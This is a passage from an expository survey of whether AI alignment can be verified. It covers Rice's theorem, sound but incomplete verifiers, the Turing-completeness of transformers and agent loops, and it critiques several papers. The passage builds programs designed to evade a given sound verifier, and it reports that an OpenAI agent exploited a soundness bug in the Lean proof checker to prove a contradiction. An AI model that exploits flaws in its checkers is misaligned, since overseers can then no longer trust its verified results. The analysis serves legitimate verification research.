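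The problem remains undecidable because the proof of Rice's theorem never uses J. Whether the two reports are the same depends only on what the program publishes, and some programs meet the rule while others do not. If we know that a program halts on both memos, we can run it on each and compare the reports. But if the program also receives a request, which can be any text, it could reveal the memo only when the request is at least as long, in characters, as the number of steps M takes to halt on w. Such a program always halts, but deciding whether it ever leaks the memo would solve the halting problem.

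The same reasoning applies to a rule that a lending model must give the same answer when only the applicant's sex changes. Baldan and colleagues prove a related result for hyperproperties, which are conditions on whole sets of program states.

An agent that acts in a loop raises a similar difficulty, because outputs that are harmless on their own may be harmful together. Suppose an agent sends the database DEL and then ETE, and the database joins them into one command. The DELETE judge would accept each output. Melo and colleagues note that a judge defined on one sample from a language model gives no guarantee about an agent built around that model. J could instead judge the record of everything the agent has done so far. The question would still be undecidable, because an agent that acts only once is a special case.

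### Random outputs

Many AI models choose their outputs partly at random, so M(i) may differ between runs. Fox notes that deterministic Turing machines can compute whatever probabilistic ones can, although they may take longer. One way to see this is to treat the random choices as part of the input, which makes "never outputs DELETE, whatever the random choices" an ordinary alignment property over longer inputs.

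A more realistic standard might allow DELETE with a probability of at most one in a million on each input, but it would be no easier to verify. A program that makes no random choices also counts as a probabilistic program, and its probability of returning DELETE on a given input is either 0 or 1. It therefore meets the relaxed standard exactly when it never returns DELETE, so a verifier for the relaxed standard would also solve the original problem.

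### Judges that nobody can compute or agree on

Melo and colleagues mention arguments that human values may be contradictory or impossible to compute, but they set this aside as a matter of outer alignment. Rice's theorem does not require human values to be computable, because in Fox's statement a property can be any collection of computable functions, whether or not an algorithm can recognise its members.

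Suppose, for example, that an AI assistant writes small programs, and J accepts an output if and only if it is a program that eventually stops. No algorithm computes this J. If a model returns the same program p every time, deciding whether the model is aligned means deciding whether p stops. With a computable judge we could at least check a single output, but with this J even that may be impossible.

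A judge J that no algorithm can compute may also make alignment a trivial property. Suppose that each input is a program and that J accepts only the correct answer to whether it halts. Every input then has an acceptable output, as Melo and colleagues require, but no model can answer correctly every time. On the lenient reading, a model that never answers is aligned and a model that gives one wrong answer is not, so the question is undecidable. On the strict reading, which requires an answer to every input, no model is aligned, and a verifier can return "misaligned" for all of them. Unless J is computable, the strict reading therefore also needs the assumption that some program can meet the standard.

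Contradictory values have a similar effect. If one group accepts only OK on some input and another accepts only NO, no model can satisfy both groups. On the strict reading, the verifier can again answer "not aligned" for every model, which is correct but useless.

Großmann argues that the problem is deeper, since values differ between people, change over time and may change because of the AI systems people use. Each precise standard still gives its own yes-or-no question, which is undecidable if the property is non-trivial. Without a precise standard, the theorem doesn't apply, because there is no such question for an algorithm to answer. A proof of alignment would also be impossible, because there would be no definite statement to prove.

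### Every input and almost every input

An alignment property has to hold on every input, including long strings of nonsense that no user will ever type. We could restrict it to a chosen set of inputs, as Baldan and colleagues do in one of their examples. If the set is finite and the program always stops, we can decide whether the property holds by running the program on each input. If the program may run forever, the question is undecidable even for a single input, because the program called `lenient` in the earlier proof does the same thing on every input.

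A developer might instead accept a model that fails on fewer than one in a million of the inputs it receives in use. Whether a program meets this standard is still undecidable for programs that may never stop. The program `lenient` outputs DELETE either on every input or on none, so its failure rate is 100% or zero, and even a rough estimate of the rate would reveal whether M halts on w.

For programs that always stop, however, we can estimate the failure rate if J is computable and we can calculate how often each input occurs. We first find a length beyond which all inputs together make up less than one in ten million of those met in use. There are only finitely many shorter inputs, so we can run the program on each of them and add up the frequencies of those on which it fails. The result is within one in ten million of the true failure rate, which is enough to distinguish a rate below one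 in a million from a rate above two in a million. A program like `detour` misbehaves only on inputs above some unknown length, but inputs beyond our cutoff are too rare to add much to the failure rate. A tolerance of zero would bring back the original problem if inputs of every length can occur.

Trying all the shorter inputs would take far too long in practice, but random sampling is often feasible. If a model passes on three million inputs drawn at random from those it receives in use, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a million. Unlike a result from exhaustive testing, this conclusion is statistical and could be wrong.

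Both methods assume that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those we planned for. The red planner would pass every test in mazes with red doors and fail once the doors were blue. An attacker who looks for inputs that cause failures can make a rare input common. Even without an attacker, rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale, as Großmann warns. A model that fails on one request in a million and answers a billion a day will fail about a thousand times daily.

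## What a sound verifier can and cannot confirm

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always stops with the correct yes or no. It does not rule out weaker verifiers, such as one that only confirms violations, or one that passes some aligned models and gives no verdict on the rest. A verifier is sound if it never passes a model that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every model that has it. A verifier that never passes anything is sound but useless, so a sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many models it can pass.

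For the DELETE judge, violations are easier to confirm than compliance. On the lenient reading, a program violates the rule if it outputs DELETE on some input. To search for a violation, we run the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. We limit the steps in each round because the run on any one input may never end. If the program outputs DELETE on the 40th input after 900 steps, we will find this in round 900. Anyone can then check the violation by running the program on that input for that many steps. The same search works for any judge function J, because J always stops and we can apply it to each output as it appears.

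No algorithm can confirm compliance for every compliant program. The program `lenient` complies exactly when M never halts on w, so such an algorithm would also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

An attacker therefore needs to find only one bad input, while a defender must establish a claim about all inputs. Kang and Kim prove that a better search cannot remove this asymmetry, even if an AI model trained on every known exploit proposes the inputs to try. For any computable method of proposing inputs and any computable rule for when to give up, the search will report "no violation found" for infinitely many programs that do have a violation. A better method finds more violations within a given budget, but failing to find one still doesn't establish that a program is safe.

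### Two levels of difficulty

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies questions by how many times "for every" and "there is" must alternate when we state them. The condition after these phrases must be one that a program can check in finite time. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement has the form "some number passes this check", and a Π1 ("pi-one") statement has the form "every number passes this check". "M halts on w" is Σ1 because it means that, for some number n, M has stopped after n steps. The confirmable questions are exactly the Σ1 questions, since an algorithm can try one number after another until one passes.

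Alignment on the lenient reading is a Π1 question. It means that for every input i and every number of steps s, if the model returns an output on i within s steps, J accepts that output. The two "for every" phrases count as one because a single number can encode both i and s.

Pérez-Acle proves that the rule "never open the safe" is as hard as any Π1 question, and the same proof works for the rule "never output DELETE". For any statement of the form "every number u passes the check Q", we can write a program that ignores its input, tries u = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs DELETE at the first u that fails. This program is aligned on the lenient reading if and only if the statement is true. The Goldbach program is an example.

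Alignment on the strict reading means that for every input i there is a number of steps s within which the model returns an output that J accepts. This makes it a Π2 question. To show that it is as hard as any Π2 question, we take a statement of the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass the check Q" and write a program that, on input n, tries m = 0, 1, 2, ... and returns OK at the first m that passes. The program answers every input if and only if the statement is true.

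The twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, has this form: for every n, there are two primes above n that differ by two. The corresponding program searches for such a pair above n and returns OK when it finds one. Running the Goldbach program for long enough will reveal if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but if the twin prime conjecture is false, its program will run forever on some input, and we could never tell from the run that it wouldn't stop.

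Pérez-Acle measures the gap between the two levels with an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. With this oracle we could decide alignment on the lenient reading by checking whether the search for a violation ever stops. Deciding alignment on the strict reading would take a stronger oracle, one that determines whether programs that can use the first oracle halt.

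If we know that a program stops on every input, the gap between the two readings disappears. A verifier can therefore confirm any violation, even on the strict reading, if the developer enforces a time limit on each answer, but it still cannot confirm compliance over all inputs.

### Which rules finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. A rulebook covers a program only if the program has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A systematic search will eventually find a certificate if one exists but may run forever if none does, so the programs a rulebook covers always form a confirmable set. Every confirmable set also has such a rulebook, because the certificate can be the number of steps the confirming algorithm needs.

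Pérez-Acle proves the following for rules about safety, confidentiality and response:

| Rule | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program? | Level of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No | Π1 |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report for both memos | No | No | Π2 |
| Response: answer every customer eventually | No | No | Π2 |

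The safety rule works like the DELETE rule. For the confidentiality rule, a sound verifier can't be guaranteed to confirm either compliance or violations, as two small programs show. One simulates M on w and, if M halts, publishes which memo it received. It complies exactly when M never halts, so compliance is not confirmable. The other publishes 0 immediately if it receives the first memo, but only after M halts if it receives the second. It breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, because one report then stays empty, so violations are not confirmable either. This result assumes that an observer cannot distinguish a program that has stopped from one that is still running.

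Violations of the response rule are not confirmable, because `strict` fails to answer if and only if M never halts on w. Compliance is not confirmable either. To show this, we use a program that, on input n, simulates M on w for n steps, then loops forever if M has halted and answers otherwise. This program answers every customer if and only if M never halts on w.

A sound rulebook that cannot be complete always misses infinitely many programs, because we could add any finite number of them to it.

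Pérez-Acle also gives a general test for rules about visible behaviour. A finite record lists some events that a program produces on finitely many inputs. A category of programs is confirmable if and only if an algorithm can list finite records such that a program belongs to the category exactly when its behaviour includes at least one of them. "Outputs DELETE on some input" passes because an algorithm can list the records "DELETE on the first input", "DELETE on the second input" and so on. "Never outputs DELETE" fails because a program that has not output DELETE so far may still do so later. "Answers every input" fails because no finite record covers every input.

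The proof uses halting in two ways. First, suppose that a program p belongs to the category, but a program q that does everything p does and more does not. We write a program that behaves like p while it simulates M on w, and continues like q if M halts. Second, suppose that p belongs to the category, but no program that produces only a finite part of p's behaviour does. We write a program that behaves like p while it simulates M on w, and stops acting if M halts. In both cases, the new program belongs to the category exactly when M never halts on w, so the category is not confirmable.

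A quick way to apply the theorem is to check whether a program that never does anything visible complies with a rule or violates it. If it complies, compliance is not confirmable unless every program complies, and the same holds for violation. This silent program complies with the DELETE rule, so compliance with that rule is not confirmable. It violates the response rule, so violations of that rule are not confirmable.

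The Rice–Shapiro theorem is an older result of the same kind about the functions that programs compute. If a property of these functions is confirmable, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of the function does, where a finite part is a table of finitely many inputs and their outputs. Rice's theorem follows from this result. If a property were decidable, both the property and its opposite would be confirmable. The empty table is part of every function, so whichever of the two holds for the empty table would hold for every function, and the property would be trivial. Pérez-Acle's theorem extends the idea to events that are not part of a program's final output, such as publishing a report.

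Based on this theorem, Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to ask for something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. But this does not replace a prohibition, since a program can publish the statement and then output DELETE. A gatekeeper who needs the prohibition has to accept an incomplete verifier, restrict what programs can do while they run, or set a time budget. A time budget makes these questions decidable but can make the check very slow.

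All these results assume that programs are written in a Turing-complete language with no limit on running time, that the rule concerns only visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs evidence a machine can check.

### An aligned program that the verifier misses

Pérez-Acle shows how to construct an aligned program that a given sound verifier misses. Let V be a program that checks certificates, so that V(p, c) is true if c certifies that p never outputs DELETE. The new program looks for a certificate for itself:

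```
def silent(x):
    for c in all_certificates():
        if V(own_code, c):
            return "DELETE"
```

If a certificate existed, the program would find it and output DELETE, so V would have certified a misaligned program. V is sound, so there is no such certificate. The search therefore never ends and the program never outputs anything. It is aligned on the lenient reading, but V can never certify it.

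This program contains V's code plus a fixed amount of extra code, so if V has n bits, the program has about n bits. In Pérez-Acle's implementation, the extra code took fewer than a thousand characters. The self-referential model M′ defeats a verifier that must always give a verdict. The program `silent` shows that a verifier cannot avoid the problem by withholding its verdict in difficult cases.

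One might suspect that a sound verifier misses only odd programs that never answer. A small change to the construction shows otherwise:

```
def answering(x):
    for c in first_certificates(len(x)):
        if V(own_code, c):
            return "DELETE"
    return "OK"
```

On an input of n characters, this program checks only the first n certificates. If any certificate certified the program, the program would output DELETE on every sufficiently long input. V is sound, so this never happens, and the program returns OK on every input. It is aligned on both readings and computes the same function as the one-line program `return "OK"`. V may well pass the short program but not the long one. Pérez-Acle gives a similar construction for the response rule, but the published version searches all certificates before answering, so it would never answer. Limiting the search on each input corrects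 this.

### Systems that can answer "don't know"

Panigrahy and Sharan (*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, 2025) study AI systems that can answer "don't know" when asked about a program. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted by a group of people if those people assume it is accurate. A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

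Their main example concerns halting, but they extend it to harmful behaviour and to any non-trivial semantic property. If the harmful behaviour is outputting DELETE, we can write a program that runs the system A to check whether the program itself ever outputs DELETE. If A returns "never", the program outputs DELETE. Otherwise, it returns OK. An accurate system cannot return "never", because the program would then output DELETE. The program therefore always returns OK, and A has to return "don't know". Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program never outputs DELETE, so they can solve a problem that A cannot.

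This version assumes that A always stops and that running A does not itself cause the forbidden behaviour. For halting, Panigrahy and Sharan do not need A to stop, because they give the program a written record of A's reasoning to check instead of having it run A.

Allowing A to give probabilities does not remove the problem. Suppose that A always halts, and that whenever it estimates the probability that a program halts or does not halt, its estimate is within 0.25 of the true probability. Panigrahy and Sharan show that some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet A always declines to answer for that program.

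The result is narrower than the term "human-level" suggests. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system is not human-level if it fails to solve a single problem that a human can solve, and they acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human proof also depends on the premise that A is accurate. Giving A the same premise would not help, because the program would still output DELETE if A answered "never". A different verifier could safely give the correct answer, and a person would face the same difficulty as A if the program depended on that person's verdict. The theorem therefore identifies a limit on judging programs that react to one's own judgement, and does not show that people reason better than machines. It also shows that a sound verifier can fail to confirm that a program is aligned even when the verifier's users have a short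 proof that it is.

### Complexity is not the obstacle

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that sound verifiers fail when what they check is too complex. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million copies of the letter A have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random letters almost certainly have high complexity.

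Hasan considers records of single interactions, not whole programs. Each record contains an input, an output and a policy, and complies if the output satisfies the policy. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, can express claims about complexity, and has proofs that an algorithm can list. Hasan also assumes that for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the records of that length comply, which guarantees that some compliant records have very high complexity.

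The theorem is that, for large enough n, the theory cannot prove "x complies and has complexity above n" for any record x. If it could, a program could list proofs until it found one of such a statement, then output the record x in that statement. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus roughly log n bits to specify n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. The complexity of x would then be below n, so the theory would have proved a false statement.

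A verifier can check whether any single interaction is compliant, however complex it is, by running the judge function J, because J always stops. For the DELETE judge, this means scanning the output for the word DELETE. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem only rules out proving compliance and high complexity together. The difficulty comes entirely from proving high complexity, which a verifier does not need to do.

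Whole programs can also be complex without being hard to verify. A program might store a million random letters, never use them, and return OK on every input. This program is complex, but a verifier can pass it once it detects that the letters are never used. This is consistent with Pérez-Acle's result that each sound verifier misses some aligned program of about its own size, since the result doesn't imply that the verifier misses every larger program.

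### What a verifier can still guarantee

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier of highly expressive AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A gatekeeper can still be useful without being complete. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit. The gatekeeper needs a set that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If it must always reach a decision, it can do this job exactly when some such set is decidable. If it may never reach a decision on some programs, a confirmable set is enough.

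If the gatekeeper must admit every aligned program, the only suitable set is the set of all aligned programs, which is neither decidable nor confirmable. The obligation therefore has to be narrower, but narrowing it is not always enough. Suppose each program is labelled "mandatory" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every aligned program labelled "mandatory". Infinitely many aligned programs are now optional, but judging the mandatory ones is as hard as the original problem. Pérez-Acle also shows that random choices don't help a gatekeeper that must have no chance of admitting a forbidden program.

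Suppose a company has to admit customer-service programs that choose their replies from a fixed list. In the company's programming language, a program can output text only through a `return` instruction. The verifier admits a program if every `return` is followed by a fixed text in quotation marks and none of these texts contains DELETE. It checks this by reading the code once, so it always stops.

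| Program | Aligned on the lenient reading? | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "OK" | Yes | Yes |
| Simulates M on w, then returns "OK" | Yes | Yes |
| Returns its input | No | No |
| Returns its input, or "OK" if the input contains DELETE | Yes | No |
| Has `return "DELETE"` in a branch that never runs | Yes | No |
| Goldbach program | Only if the conjecture is true | No |

The verifier is sound on the lenient reading because an admitted program can only output one of the texts that the verifier has read. The verifier can pass the program that simulates M without determining whether M halts, since the program is aligned either way. Rice's theorem does not forbid this check because the check depends on the program's text, not the function it computes.

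The verifier is incomplete because it also refuses some aligned programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, conclude that whitelists and certifications can only give imperfect safety for AI agents that can run arbitrary programs. The verifier in this example is imperfect because it refuses some safe programs, but it doesn't admit dangerous ones.

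A developer can often rewrite a refused program so that it passes. Suppose the verifier also admits programs that send every output through a standard filter, which replaces any text containing DELETE with OK. A developer can add this filter to any program, and if the program is already aligned, the filter never changes its output. Every function that is aligned on the lenient reading therefore has at least one program that the verifier admits, even though the verifier refuses some aligned programs.

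This is impossible on the strict reading, because no sound verifier can admit a program for every strictly aligned function. The company could ensure that admitted programs always answer by requiring every loop to repeat a fixed number of times and every path through the code to end in a `return`, but the verifier would still exclude some aligned behaviour. Since the admitted programs form a confirmable set, an algorithm can list them. We can then write a new program that, on the nth input, runs the nth program on the list, returns YES if that program returned OK, and returns OK otherwise. The new program always gives an acceptable answer but differs from every admitted program on at least one input, so the verifier excludes its behaviour however developers write the code.

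A verifier can admit more programs if developers supply proofs with their code. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start of a run and that every step preserves. For example, a program might keep its next reply in a variable, set that variable to OK at the start, and later change it only to YES, NO or OK. The invariant is that the variable contains one of these three words. The verifier checks that the invariant holds at the start, that no instruction can break it, and that it rules out DELETE. These finite checks cover every input and any number of steps, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each run.

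The guarantee also depends on the verifier's own code being sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Kang and Kim point out that this is another Π1 claim and that testing cannot establish it. They cite Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Version 4.32.1 fixed a soundness error in Lean's core that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had exploited in two ways to prove a contradiction.

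## Whether neural networks and AI agents fall under the theorem

Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must judge every program in a Turing-complete language. A verifier for AI may have an easier job, such as judging only transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The theorem still applies if transformers can do everything that the programs in the proofs do. This depends on how much memory a system has, how many steps it may take and how many different inputs it can receive.

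Theorems about what a type of network can compute often have the form "for every Turing machine, some weights make the network simulate it". Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If an algorithm can calculate those weights from the machine's instructions, no verifier can judge every network of this type, because some behave like `lenient` or `strict`. Such a theorem gives no information about the weights that training produces, so showing that a trained model can simulate any machine requires examining that model.

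### A single forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a feed-forward network, it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Melo and colleagues point out that such a network always stops, and that adding finitely many layers keeps the amount of computation fixed. An L-bit input has 2^L possible values, and a verifier can run the network on each and apply the judge function J. A network with a 10-bit input needs 1,024 runs. Alignment is therefore decidable, although the number of runs soon becomes impractical as L grows. Melo and colleagues suggest listing the regions of the input space on which the network is linear, which may take less work than listing the inputs.

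The same reasoning covers one forward pass of a language model. The model's context window holds at most N tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are only finitely many texts of at most N tokens, so a verifier can in principle check the model's next token for each of them.

A question about infinitely many inputs can still be decidable. Suppose a network's inputs can be any real numbers and its only non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. The question "can the output exceed 1?" then involves only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, and Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every question of this kind. The language of these questions can't define the whole numbers, so it can't express "M halts after some number of steps". Gumbau Mezquita uses Tarski's result to characterise narrow AI, as opposed to general AI.

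### Generating text

A language model generates text by choosing one token, adding it to the text and running another forward pass. The software around the model usually stops this loop when the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length. With a maximum length, each prompt has finitely many possible outputs, and if prompts also have a maximum length, alignment is decidable.

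Many products choose each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. In exact arithmetic, softmax, the usual formula for these probabilities, never gives a token zero probability. Every text within the limit is then possible, including DELETE, so a verifier can fail the model without looking at its weights. The verdict depends on the weights only if the software discards unlikely tokens or the standard tolerates a small probability of failure.

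Removing the length limit doesn't make a model Turing-complete if its window stays fixed. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) describes the usual assumption that the next token depends only on the last N tokens. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, those N tokens determine everything that follows. A model with two tokens and a window of three has only eight full windows, so within eight steps it must either stop or return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever. The same holds for any vocabulary and any fixed window, though the cycle may be extremely long. A verifier can therefore see everything the model will ever output by running it until it stops or starts to repeat.

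### Networks that can simulate any machine

The early universality theorems avoid this limit by assuming that networks calculate with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, can simulate any Turing machine using finitely many neurons and rational weights. A neuron can store a stack of zeros and ones in the base-4 digits of a number between 0 and 1, with the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. A stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The top item is 1 because the number is at least 3/4. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for a stack that contains only 0.

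Two such stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape, one for the squares to the left of the head and one for those to the right. But each new item needs two more bits, so a 16-bit number can hold at most eight items. With fixed precision, the network has finitely many states, so it is no longer Turing-complete.

Pérez, Barceló and Marinković proved a similar result for transformers in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021). Their transformer outputs the simulated machine's state and movement at each step. It then uses attention, which lets a transformer draw on other positions in a text, to find what the machine last wrote on the current square. The proof assumes unlimited precision and unlimited steps.

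*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) assumes a more realistic precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve some simple step-by-step problems. If it first generates a chain of thought of about t tokens, which it can reread, it can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Limiting the length of the chain of thought therefore limits how long a computation the transformer can simulate this way.

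Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of weights fixed. Their transformer can simulate a Turing machine on inputs of any length, but its context window has to grow with the memory the machine uses. In each of these proofs, some resource has no upper limit, and the researchers choose the weights directly instead of training them.

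### A trained model as a general-purpose computer

Schuurmans and colleagues tested a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing its weights. Its context window had a fixed size but moved along a string of unlimited length. At each step, the model reads the symbols at the front of the string, the software adds the model's output to the far end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The window eventually reaches this output, so the string serves as memory.

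This process is equivalent to a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a finite list of rules, each of which matches the first few symbols of a string. For example, if the string is ABC and a rule maps AB to X, the system adds X to the end and deletes A, which leaves BCX. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that rules that match only two symbols are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Each symbol in their construction records the content of a tape square, whether the machine's head is there, and a control mark. For a string of length n, simulating a move to the left takes a number of steps proportional to n, and a move to the right takes a number proportional to n³.

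Some rules must add two symbols at once. Without them the string could never grow, and the system would be a linear bounded automaton, a machine whose memory is limited to the space its input occupies.

The construction converts a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols into 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a single system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its input, that got Gemini to apply all 2,027 rules correctly under greedy decoding. Every step of every simulation uses one of these rules, so a model that passes this finite test can carry out a computation of any length if it always gives the same output for the same window.

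Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every starting string, whether this system will stop. As with the HaltHarm program, the system is fixed and known while its input varies. It may still be possible to judge the system as a whole. If one of the 262 symbols stood for DELETE and the universal machine could be made to write it, a verifier could fail the system at once, as it could the interpreter that runs any program it receives. The result also depends on software that stores an unlimited string and moves the window along it, which ordinary chat products don't do. It doesn't show that Gemini simulates Turing machines when it answers everyday questions.

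### Agents that run in a loop

In an AI agent, software repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. Melo and colleagues warn that such a loop can run forever even if every call to the model finishes. Some reasoning models add another loop, in which software replaces the model's attempt to finish thinking with the word "Wait". The most autonomous agents also write and run their own code.

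The model inside such an agent can be very simple. A universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols needs at most 30 instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and a small feed-forward network could store them. If the surrounding software keeps track of the state and supplies an unlimited tape, the system is Turing-complete, even though every question about the network's own outputs is decidable. The undecidability comes from running the network in a loop with unlimited memory, so it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

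An agent that can execute code may behave like the interpreter described earlier. If its instructions are to run any file it receives and send the output to the database, no algorithm can decide, for every file, whether the agent will send DELETE. This assumes that the agent follows its instructions and that the file can use as much time and memory as it needs.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that misalignment is inevitable once AI systems are general enough to be universal computers. Undecidability doesn't imply this. A Turing-complete language contains the program `return "OK"`, which is aligned under the DELETE judge, and an agent capable of universal computation might still never do anything forbidden.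 The paper's experiments measured how easily language models changed their opinions when debating ethical questions, which doesn't test the claim about computability.

Real agents have finite memory. Melo and colleagues accept that a computer with B bits of memory has at most 2^B states, so questions about it are decidable in principle. They reply that checking it takes a much larger computer, which in turn takes a still larger one to check, and so on. But a verifier needs only about 2B bits to store the simulated memory and a step counter. It can simulate the computer for up to 2^B steps, by which time the computer has stopped or repeated a state. The check is impractical for large B because the number of steps can grow exponentially with B.

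Melo and colleagues are right that no verifier is at the top of this hierarchy. The self-referential model M′ has to run the verifier, so it needs at least as much memory as the verifier does. If the verifier covers only computers up to some size, M′ can therefore be too large for it. Treating memory as unlimited is a reasonable idealisation for an agent that can rent more storage whenever it runs out, but less so for a program on a sealed device.

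### Guaranteed halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues conclude that if an autonomous system always halts, its alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable. This is false if the system accepts inputs of any length. The construction by Englert and colleagues described earlier gives a counterexample:

```
def timed(x):
    if halts_within(M, w, len(x)):
        return "DELETE"
    return "OK"
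```

This program always halts, but it is aligned exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can correctly decide alignment for every program of this form.

The claim does hold for the feed-forward networks that Melo and colleagues start with, because those networks always halt and take inputs of exactly L bits. Neither condition is enough alone, since `lenient` may run forever on every input and `timed` has infinitely many inputs.

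A fixed cutoff guarantees that an agent halts, and it can also make the agent's behavior decidable. Suppose an agent may call its model at most T times, each call reads at most N tokens, and every tool has similar limits. The agent can then read only a limited part of even the longest input, so there are finitely many cases to check. `timed` is not such an agent, because its running time grows with its input. Melo and colleagues mention a global counter of execution steps as one way to force a stop. If that counter has a fixed maximum, "never outputs DELETE" is decidable.

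If inputs have no maximum length, a different judge can make the question undecidable again. This judge rejects OK on input i exactly when M halts on w within as many steps as i has characters. It always accepts NO and always rejects DELETE, so it meets both of Melo and colleagues' requirements. A program that always returns OK is aligned under this judge if and only if M never halts on w. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every judge, whether this program is aligned.

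For the DELETE judge, the main cases are as follows:

| Systems the verifier must judge | Does it output DELETE on a given input? | Does it output DELETE on any input? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with a fixed window | Decidable | Decidable |
| Agents with fixed limits on calls, reading and tools | Decidable | Decidable |
| Programs that always stop but accept inputs of any length | Decidable | Undecidable |
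| Agents with unlimited time and memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

### Transformers that read texts of any length

The difference between checking one input and checking all possible inputs also matters for transformers with no fixed context window. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study the problem of whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, however long. If acceptance represents a violation, this is the question of whether the model is misaligned. They prove that this problem is undecidable for transformers as theorists usually define them, even though each forward pass stops. It becomes decidable if the transformer's arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, although it can still be very hard.

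Whether a transformer accepts any text at all can depend on whether a machine M halts on an input w, even if the transformer doesn't simulate M. Suppose the transformer checks whether a text is a complete record of M's run on w. It accepts the text if the record starts correctly, each step follows from the one before, and the last step is a halt, and it rejects all other texts. The transformer therefore accepts some text if and only if M halts on w. To check records of every length, it must compare distant parts of the text exactly, which a network with fixed precision may not be able to do.

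Großmann cites a decidable case from Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026): transformers with unique hard attention, where each attention unit takes its information from a single position instead of averaging over many. If the network doesn't add a new value for every position, it can have only finitely many internal values, however long the text is, because each layer combines a limited number of values from a finite set. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer's description.

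### Finite hardware of every size

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt, as Melo and colleagues propose, still leaves alignment undecidable. The objection relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of people and the relation "is a parent of". Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm every sentence of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures.

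The proof again uses halting:

1. From a Turing machine M, write a sentence which states that a structure is a full record of a halting run of M. The objects are points in time and squares on the tape.
2. The sentence requires the record to start correctly, follow M's instructions at every step and contain a halting state.
3. If M halts, its run gives a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, there is no such structure.
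4. The opposite sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can confirm every case of non-halting.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, which is correct if the configurations can be of any size. But Gumbau Mezquita also grants that safety is decidable for a single fixed structure. It is also decidable for all structures up to a given size, because there are only finitely many of them if we ignore the names of their objects. If a developer guarantees that a system will never use more than a certain amount of memory, Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to it.

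The objection works against Melo and colleagues for the same reason that `timed` does. `timed` has finitely many inputs of any one length, and there are finitely many hardware configurations of any one size, but there is no largest length or size. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it may produce next. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate for today's hardware if the system can acquire more, but it doesn't rule out a certificate for every configuration below an enforced limit.

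### Systems that modify themselves

To study self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita uses a transition operator, a computable function that takes any program and returns its modified version. The main theorem considers whether a modification preserves a property P, meaning that the program has P afterwards if and only if it had P before. It makes these assumptions:

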